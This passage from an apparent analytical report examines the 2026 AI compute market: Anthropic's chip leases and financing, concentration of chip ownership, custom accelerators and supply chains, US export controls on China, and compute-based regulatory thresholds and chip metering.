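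Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 site (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on computing in all of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. The deal is strong evidence of a shortage at Anthropic, but weaker evidence of one across the industry, because xAI was willing to rent out an entire data centre.

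By late 2026 there were signs of excess too, including unsold Nvidia servers, reports of falling rents and the drop in chip companies' shares. Epoch AI's November overview still described demand as outstripping supply. A shortage of chips, a shortage of buildings with power and a shortage of customers would each leave a different pattern:

| What to watch | Too few chips | Too few powered buildings | Too few customers |
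|---|---|---|---|
| Rents for chips already running | rise | rise | fall |
| New servers | sell at once | pile up | pile up |
| Extra cost of short contracts | high | high | disappears |
| Tokens served | grow as fast as supply allows | grow as fast as supply allows | slow down even as prices fall |

Late 2026 fits the middle column best. Suppliers had servers they couldn't sell, yet B200 rents rose sharply over the autumn. Weak demand would have pulled those rents down. If rents fall while the number of tokens served keeps growing fast, that would suggest supply is catching up, but if token growth slows as well, that would suggest customers have reached the limit of what they want to buy.

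List prices of closed models are a poor indicator of chip scarcity because developers seldom change them. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in only 0.9 per cent of weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5 per cent for open ones. Prices of open models are more useful because many hosts compete to sell the same model. A fall in these prices could come from better software as easily as from idle chips. But if most hosts raised the price of a model at about the same time, the most likely reason would be that the chips to run it had become scarcer.

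## Which companies control the compute

In a shortage, whoever controls the chips can choose whose work runs first. That control has several parts, and different companies often hold them:

- the designer of a chip decides what it does well and who may buy it
- the manufacturer limits how many exist
- the owner collects the rent and chooses the tenants
- the tenant has the use of the chip for as long as the contract lasts
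- the operator decides what runs on it, such as a training run or free users' questions

Google designs TPUs, owns most of them and runs Gemini on them, but depends on TSMC to make them. Anthropic owns almost none of the hardware it uses.

### What Anthropic controls

In April Anthropic (2026) explained that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. TSMC makes all three. The other parts of control vary from contract to contract:

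| Hardware | Designer | Owner | Limit on Anthropic's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium chips at Amazon's Indiana site (about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025) | Amazon | Amazon | cloud contract |
| TPUs in Google's cloud | Google | Google | cloud contract |
| TPUs on a five-year lease (over 1 gigawatt) | Google | a company that borrows from investors | Broadcom can take over the lease if Anthropic stops paying |
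| Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) | Nvidia | SpaceX | either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Chips behind Claude on other companies' cloud services | various | the cloud company | the cloud company operates them |

Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips in the last row would raise Anthropic's total by roughly a quarter.

Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from a direct rival, since SpaceX merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX had trouble using the site itself because delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect to the company's other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The rent is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026). That is about $45 billion over three years, but the deal can be ended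 with three months' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is certain at any time. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have those three months to replace computing power equal to a quarter of its total at the end of 2025. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in rent, so it would probably end the deal only if it had a much better use for the chips.

A company called AI XPV Platform, rather than Google or Anthropic, will own the leased TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), it borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy the machines and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU it supplies, guarantees most of the loan. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on $24 billion of guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The difference is worth $660 million a year on $24 billion,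 though the guarantee accounts for only part of that because the guaranteed debt is also repaid first. A smaller developer without a supplier's backing would have to pay more for the same machines, if it could borrow at all.

Google gives similar support to five data centres, totalling 1.43 gigawatts, that the cloud company Fluidstack is renting on Anthropic's behalf. At one of them, Lake Mariner, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying. Google, whose models compete with Claude, could then become the tenant of a building meant for Anthropic.

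Google also owns shares in Anthropic, as do Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). A supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its stake. That makes a sudden break unlikely, but a cloud company that is short of chips could still put its own models ahead of Anthropic's.

Anthropic has responded by adding suppliers. It signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with the new cloud company Volta (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) describes talks with Meta, another rival. Most of the capacity still comes from the largest companies. Amazon is to supply up to 5 gigawatts under a ten-year deal worth more than $100 billion, according to inter.capital. The April agreement with Google and Broadcom is for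 about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, according to Quartz (2026).

Totals for Anthropic's spending commitments depend on what they include. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing, or up to $750 billion with chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also reports plans for Anthropic's own data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Even $475 billion is about seven years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

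Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it needs the chips. Many of its customers can cut their use with little or no notice, and in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Kahn reports that Anthropic now offers companies lower token prices if they commit to spending a minimum amount over several years. If demand fell, Anthropic would still decide what ran on its rented chips but might not be able to afford them for long.

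### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company, even if one tenant uses it full-time. The table shows these estimates alongside Epoch AI's figures for the five developers that probably had the most computing power. All figures are for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Company | Owned | Used by its AI developers | 90% interval for use |
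|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | about 5 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Microsoft | about 3.5 | no estimate | |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | no estimate | |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | about 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| Oracle | about 1 | no estimate | |
| SpaceXAI | most of what it used | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |

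OpenAI may have used slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind, but the ranges overlap so much that the chance it was ahead is only about 60 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), much of Google's computing power goes to outside customers and other internal work. The range for DeepMind is so wide because Google doesn't publish the exact split.

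The five developers together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six, so the five used between 38 per cent and about half of the running total. The rest served smaller developers, open models, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Analysts thought Meta split its chips about evenly between that kind of work and frontier AI in mid-2025.

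A company that owns its chips can reallocate them without buying more. If Google moved a tenth of its chips to DeepMind, DeepMind's computing power would rise by nearly a third. For a similar increase, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rent from a company with spare chips. Google might have to break contracts to move that many, though, because about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which also runs Gemini for companies.

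Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share of the world's total from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of computing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but gaps in coverage alone are unlikely to explain such a large change.

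The order of the five developers has probably changed since the end of 2025. OpenAI then had 1.9 gigawatts, and an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI give both companies 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing faster. SpaceXAI has rented out a site that held about half of its 2025 total, though it is also expanding Colossus 2. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, also rents capacity from SpaceX, so even Google doesn't have enough of its own chips running where and when it needs them.

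### How long two labs can outgrow the world

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's triples. After *t* years their share is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

which doubles in about two and a half years. The table also works out how much of each year's new computing power the two labs would need, and repeats the calculation with the world growing 2.6-fold a year, close to the rate that recent chip sales imply.

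| Year | Share of all computing power, world triples | Share of new computing power, world triples | Share of all, world grows 2.6-fold | Share of new, world grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 47% | 58% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | impossible | impossible |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | impossible | impossible |

A small difference in the world's growth rate shortens the expansion from five years to three. The labs would also have difficulty before they reached the last possible row, because Google, Meta and everyone else would be left with only the rest of each year's chips. Renting chips away from their current users, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, would help a little.

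Once the two labs used most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry's compute quadrupled too. With performance per dollar improving 49 per cent a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually, from about $1 trillion to more than $7 trillion in two years. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The labs' revenue may set a limit sooner, and Anthropic's growth had already slowed by the third quarter of 2026.

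The labs would still depend on the cloud companies they rent from even if they used half of the world's chips. But a cloud company that rented half its data centers to one lab couldn't easily replace that lab, so both would have a lot to lose from a dispute. The cloud company's smaller customers might also have few chips left to rent.

### Whether custom chips spread control

Custom accelerators might seem to work against this concentration. The argument has four steps:

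1. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so it can set high prices and choose which customers to supply first.
2. A company with a good chip of its own can refuse Nvidia's terms.
3. Many companies can develop such a chip.
4. Control of computing power therefore spreads to more companies.

Nvidia's position is strong, but it depends on a few buyers. According to Epoch AI, around half of the revenue from Nvidia's flagship AI chips in 2023 to 2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. All of these except Oracle have their own chips, and Google relies on its own the most. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that TPUs provide almost 4 million (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents. Google still buys Nvidia's chips but could do most of its work without them.

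The argument is much weaker for other companies, because few buy enough GPUs to justify designing a custom chip. Such a chip may have to replace tens of thousands of GPUs to recover its design cost, and far more if it arrives late. The main programmes outside China belong to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and all but OpenAI were already among the largest owners of AI chips.

A new chip design doesn't necessarily change who controls computing power. Google keeps most TPUs in its own data centres, and they are the reason it owns more computing power than anyone else. When a cloud company replaces GPUs with its own chips, it keeps the margin that Nvidia would have earned, but its customers still rent their computing power. The five largest owners gained market share over the same two years in which production of custom chips expanded, but custom chips may not have caused this, because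 the four owners other than Google still relied mostly on Nvidia.

The best reply to this objection is that Google sells TPUs to other companies. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind does by 2029. In September they also expected that in mid-October Google would publish its new software for running ordinary open models on TPUs, which would make the chips practical for companies that don't have engineers like Anthropic's. If many cloud companies could buy TPUs and run any popular model on them, Google's chip would compete with Nvidia's for all customers.

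Developers can also bargain better if they have several suppliers, but only if their software runs well on each supplier's chips. Suppose a lab can move 30 per cent of its work between TPUs and GPUs at short notice. If Google raises the rent on TPUs by a fifth, the lab can avoid the increase on that 30 per cent but must pay it on the rest until its engineers adapt more of the software. Anthropic has adapted its software to three families of chips, which is expensive but easier to justify for a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing.

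During the shortage, having several suppliers has helped Anthropic get more chips but not cheaper ones, since about half of its third-quarter bill was for expensive short-term capacity. So far, custom chips have shifted some control from Nvidia to Google and Amazon and given the richest developers more companies to rent from, but there is little sign that they have helped smaller developers.

### The suppliers that every design needs

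Custom chips and GPUs also come from many of the same suppliers. TSMC makes accelerators for four of the five chip designers that Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD), while the fifth, Huawei, now relies mainly on a different manufacturer. Nearly all of Huawei's chips go to Chinese customers, who own just over 5 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's data, and some of that comes from Nvidia chips. TSMC must therefore have made the chips that provide at least about 95 per cent of the total.

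| Part of control | Companies | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | TSMC | at least about 95% of the stock at the end of 2025 |
| Design | Nvidia | at most about 75% of the stock |
| Design | Google, mostly with Broadcom | about 20% of the stock; 22–30% of sales in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Ownership | five US hyperscalers | 71% of the stock |
| Use | five US developers | about 38% of the chips in operation |

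Chip manufacturing is much more concentrated than chip design. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) also make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI found that the supply of HBM and advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while factories could have made more of the processors themselves. TSMC also does much of this packaging.

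A new chip design doesn't add packaging capacity. If there is enough capacity for ten million accelerators a year and a cloud company books one million for its own chip, nine million are left for other buyers. Total computing power rises only if each new chip does more than the GPU it displaces. TSMC and the memory makers also have good reason to favour buyers who can commit billions of dollars years ahead, which again helps the largest companies.

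Broadcom works on several competing chip programmes, including Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's, so a delay at Broadcom could hold back several rivals at once. It also sells network switches to data centres that use other chips. Its role in financing could grow too. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone intend the $35 billion TPU deal to be the start of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers. Epoch AI describes the plan as an attempt to build a much larger market. Twenty gigawatts is about six times the capacity the two labs had at the end of 2025.

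Optical links also require lasers, and Nvidia, Marvell and Broadcom have each moved to secure their own supply. A newcomer that wants optical links for its chip may therefore have to buy the lasers from a competitor or wait until a competitor's orders are filled. Copper cables avoid this problem but connect smaller groups of chips.

### The newest models and last year's abilities

Who owns the chips affects which AI models users can get and what they pay. A shortage pushes developers to keep their strongest models for the customers who pay most. Google has removed its better models from free accounts, and Anthropic has made subscribers' requests use more of their quota at busy times. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, gives those times as 1 p.m. to 7 p.m. GMT, when Europe and America are both at work.

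The developers' own staff have the best access. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use in August would cost an outside company more than $600 a day, or about $150,000 per employee over 250 working days. OpenAI pays only the cost of the computing, and its staff can use a model before anyone else can buy it.

Falling inference costs work in the other direction, by making any given ability cheaper. A task that costs $100 when a new model can first do it would cost $10 after 12 to 17 months if the price of a fixed level of ability fell 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates. If scarcity raised chip rents by 40 per cent a year and providers passed on the whole increase, the same fall would take 14 to 22 months. Those rates come from years before the worst of the shortage, but they suggest that expensive chips delay the spread of an ability by months rather than stop it.

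Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put a rough limit on how long a developer can be the only one with a given capability. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a general index, Kimi K2.6 was about nine months behind in May. Both comparisons use publicly available models, so open-weight models are further behind the ones developers have internally.

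Access to a closed model six months before anyone can download one of similar ability makes little difference in translation. But it helps a great deal if a software company wants to find the flaws in its products before attackers do, because attackers can't yet download such a model. During those six months, the developer of the closed model largely decides who gets this advantage.

Running an open model also takes hardware. Kimi K2.6 fits on a server with eight H100s, which would cost about $168,000 a year at $2.40 per chip per hour. Many companies and universities can afford that, and others can buy tokens from a host. The host is often a large cloud company or a business that rents servers from one, so a user who no longer depends on OpenAI or Anthropic may still depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft for the chips.

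Organisations with equally good models may also differ in how many copies they can run. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 200,000 times as much computing power as a university with one such server. If both ran the same model, the university's agent could write code or test an idea as well as any one of OpenAI's, but OpenAI's agents could try far more ideas at once. Open weights and cheaper tokens narrow the gap in what a single agent can do much faster than the gap in how many agents each organisation can run.

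## What governments can control

Countries, like companies, differ widely in how many agents they can run at once. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American government uses export controls to keep that gap wide. Its rules rate chips mainly by arithmetic speed, although inference often depends more on memory.

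### Where the chips are

Epoch AI bases those shares on customs records and estimates of domestic production. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* instead added up individual systems and found 75 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China in early 2025. Both sets of figures reflect where the chips are rather than who uses them, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't add to China's share.

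China's total is harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's supercomputer data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and owners disclose little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power, which puts the total at roughly two million H100-equivalents. If the high estimate is right, the total is nearly 50% higher. Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

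The largest sites differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site's computing equipment has 170 megawatts of power, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with an average of about 1.1 kilowatts at OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

Arithmetic speed understates how powerful one of Horinger's planned buildings will be for inference. Epoch AI expects the building to open in early 2028 with about 76,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Together, they would match the arithmetic speed of 37,000 H100s but could read memory as fast as 91,000.

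### How export rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates chips by "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The TPP rating uses whichever number format gives the highest result. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Under rules from October 2023, most data centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more need a licence for sale to China. The limit drops to 1,600 for chips with high performance per square millimetre.

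Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below these limits.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 990 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,370 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Prefill time, if arithmetic is the limit (H100 = 1) | 1 | 6.7 |
| Time to read 80 GB of weights once | 24 ms | 20 ms |

The H20 has about one-seventh of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but it is about a fifth faster at decode for a single user, which depends on reading memory. It loses this advantage in large batches of short requests, because with 16-bit weights arithmetic becomes its limit at around 37 users, compared with 295 for the H100. The H20 regains the advantage in long conversations, where most of the time goes on reading stored context. An operator could also leave prefill to other chips and use H20s only for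 decode.

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence after all, citing the chip's memory bandwidth and its links to other chips. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Epoch AI found that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated arithmetic speed.

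BIS has since added memory bandwidth to its criteria. In January 2026 it said it would consider licences for China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, and the B200 meets neither. Exporters must also show that the sales won't reduce the supply for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. That is difficult to show during a shortage, since an H200 uses memory and packaging that could have gone into another chip. Neither limit covers the links between chips, which can nearly double a chip's capacity to run agents.

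### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could usually rent one in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its rules didn't cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, as looking for such capacity in Europe. Moonshot mainly wanted chips for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

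A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.
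- Data centres linked so that they share work and data as one system count together.
- A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts supplying such customers above the limit.
- Existing suppliers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless they are for American companies, whose suppliers must report the shipments.

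Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, which would fill roughly three of Nvidia's largest racks. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, three racks could simultaneously serve about 50,000 people making short requests, or perhaps 4,000 to 8,000 coding agents. That would be enough for a small service but not for a popular chatbot.

The limit is harder to enforce for inference than for training, because separate sites can handle different users' requests. A company could rent 200 chips from each of 20 unrelated providers and divide its users among them. Whether those sites count as linked would depend on how BIS interprets shared work and data.

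TPP causes another problem. The H20 falls just short of the chip categories that the rule covers, so a foreign data centre full of H20s may not count towards the limit. Even if it did count, 12 million TPP of H20s would have 11 times the memory bandwidth of 12 million TPP of B300s.

The rule also exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these systems as less of a security threat. But an operator can switch the same chips from recommendations to a language model, so the exemption works only if someone checks what the chips run.

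Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the cut-off may not be complete. A delay is still plausible, even though Moonshot mainly wanted the European chips for inference. A company with too few chips has to choose between serving customers and developing its next model, and putting customers first would delay Moonshot's model.

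### Whether restrictions gain or lose force

Some analysts expect chip restrictions to matter more as inference grows, because a country with few chips might have an excellent model but be unable to run it for many people. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) adds that the chip shortage gives the United States more leverage, because buyers can't easily find other suppliers.

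The H200 is the best example of how much a US government decision could change China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. The chips would provide about one and a half times the total computing power China had at the end of 2025, and their fast memory would make them even more useful for inference.

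The opposing argument is that better software and Chinese chips gradually weaken the restrictions. In July, Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems with much less computing power. This is weak evidence that efficiency alone explains the result, because Moonshot was also accused of copying abilities from American models and using restricted Nvidia chips.

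Chinese chips have a better record in inference than in training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek reportedly uses Huawei's Ascend 950 to serve its later V4 model to users, according to Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*.

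The design of Huawei's Ascend 950 reflects China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei sells one version for prefill, the 950PR, which probably uses cheaper and slower memory, and saves HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which would give it as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. The 950DT may therefore be good value for decode, but Huawei can't make many of them.

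The table shows Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except for the second row, which is calculated from Epoch AI's production figures and the chips' specifications.

| What the comparison counts | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, with all sources of memory | under 4% | not given |
| Memory bandwidth, with all sources of memory | about 5% | not given |
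| Arithmetic speed, with Chinese HBM only | about 0.5% | about 1% |
| Memory bandwidth, with Chinese HBM only | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Arithmetic speed, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | not given | about 11% |

Huawei compares better when chips are measured by bandwidth, but not nearly enough to change the conclusion. Memory is the immediate limit on its production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if the most advanced plants made nothing else. But Epoch AI expects the foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls to run out in 2026.

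Even with more memory, Huawei would be limited by its processors. SMIC, which makes them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei tries to make up for this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system uses optical links to join 384 of them, and a system due in late 2026 will join 8,192. In the larger system, though, data traveling between distant chips must cross shared links that may be congested. On optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

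Efficiency gains work differently, because both countries get most of them. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed task 3.2-fold a year, and the United States has 7.2 times as much computing power as China, China could run any given workload

12 × ln 7.2 ÷ ln 3.2 = 20 months

after the United States could, with no additional chips. Efficiency therefore erodes a restriction meant to keep a particular ability out of reach. It does little to a restriction meant to limit how many agents China can run compared with the United States, because the same software also lets American companies run more. With Huawei making less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, that ratio would widen unless China imports or smuggles many more chips, or rents them abroad.

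### Laws triggered by training compute

Governments also use computing power to decide which developers must follow safety rules. The main thresholds count operations used in training.

| Law | Trigger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ training operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ training operations; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
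| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | more than 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

These counts include some inference. California's includes generating answers during reinforcement learning, and the EU's includes generating synthetic training data. None includes the computation a finished model uses to serve customers.

A capable model can therefore stay below the thresholds. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Each token uses 32 billion weights, and at six operations per weight, the training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Twice that would still be below the EU's limit of 10²⁵. About 160 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, running inference at full speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in a day.

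Developers can also replace some training with inference. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a model with a tenth of the training can give answers of the same quality if it uses about ten times as much computing per answer. A developer that stops just below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead of continuing to 10²⁶ saves 9 × 10²⁵ operations in training. If the better-trained model uses 10¹⁵ operations per answer, about as many as a short request to Kimi K2.6, the less-trained model needs an extra 9 × 10¹⁵. After ten billion answers, the extra inference equals the training saved. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, so its developer has good reason to train past the threshold. A group that wants only a few million very good answers, for example to find flaws in software, would use less computing overall by staying below it.

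In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that if developers improve their systems mainly by having them compute longer during use, training compute stops being a good guide to what a system can do, and the laws built on it lose their basis. But he also argued that when the best results need a great deal of inference, publishing or stealing a model's weights matters less, since few people can afford to run the model at full strength. Control of chips therefore becomes more important as training thresholds become less useful.

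Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had already given a partial answer in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defended the threshold only as a first filter that regulators can apply before a model's release to decide which models deserve closer testing. The threshold still works as a filter for the largest developers, whose training runs have kept growing. A better-trained model also tends to gain more from extra thinking time, and a weak model cannot solve some problems however long it runs. In the EU, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users.

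In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball proposed regulating AI companies instead of individual models, using a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. This would cover a developer that runs thousands of agents on internal research, whatever the size of its last training run.

Revenue thresholds capture part of the same activity, because a company that sells more inference earns more. They miss inference that nobody pays for, such as a laboratory's internal agents, unless the developer's other sales are large enough to meet the threshold. They also don't reach a company that runs a very large number of agents on a model somebody else trained, because all three laws place the main duties on whoever developed or substantially modified the model.

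### Counting and metering many kinds of chip

To regulate heavy users of inference, a government would have to know who they are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for know-your-customer checks, which would require cloud companies to identify the people and firms renting their chips. Other proposals would count chips as they leave the factory, track their location or record what they do.

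Counting chips at the factory remains practical even with many designs, because one manufacturer makes nearly all the chips. Counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead would miss many of them. Groq's chips have no HBM, and the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Huawei reportedly plans to ship in 2026 probably have none either. Those 950PRs would be half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output. Satellite images can reveal a site as large as Horinger whatever chips it contains, but small inference sites are much harder to find. Even for a large site, Epoch AI has to infer the type of chip and how full the racks are.

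Once officials have counted the chips, they must convert different types to a common unit, and no single unit works well. A limit set in H100-equivalents favours chips with fast memory, while a limit set in memory bandwidth favours chips built for prefill. Regulators could set separate limits for arithmetic, memory and links, or rate chips by the tokens they produce on a standard workload. That workload would need regular updates, and chip makers would tune their software to it.

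Meters built into the chips would also measure inference poorly. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of a model's weights, so that inspectors could detect large training runs. The weights don't change during inference, so such records could identify the model but not how many agents were using it. A meter that counted arithmetic operations would show an H100 decoding for one user as almost idle, because the chip does about 1/295 of the operations it could. Every chip designer would also have to build a compatible meter, and a company such as OpenAI, which designs a chip for its own use, would be supplying the device that monitors it.

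Public records can't supply the missing information. Ríos and colleagues searched the documentation of about 3,900 popular open models for signs of the hardware used to train them. They found that 41 per cent were trained on Nvidia chips, and they found no usable information for at least 40 per cent. Companies disclose even less about the chips they use to serve their models.

Inspectors might be able to test a provider's claim about which chips it runs by examining its model's output. Different chips add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding, and Ríos and colleagues cite research that identified the hardware from the resulting differences in output. This method would not show how many chips the provider has. For rented chips, the cloud company's bills are already a fairly good record of quantity, since they list the customer, the type of chip and the hours, but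 there is no such bill when Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs.
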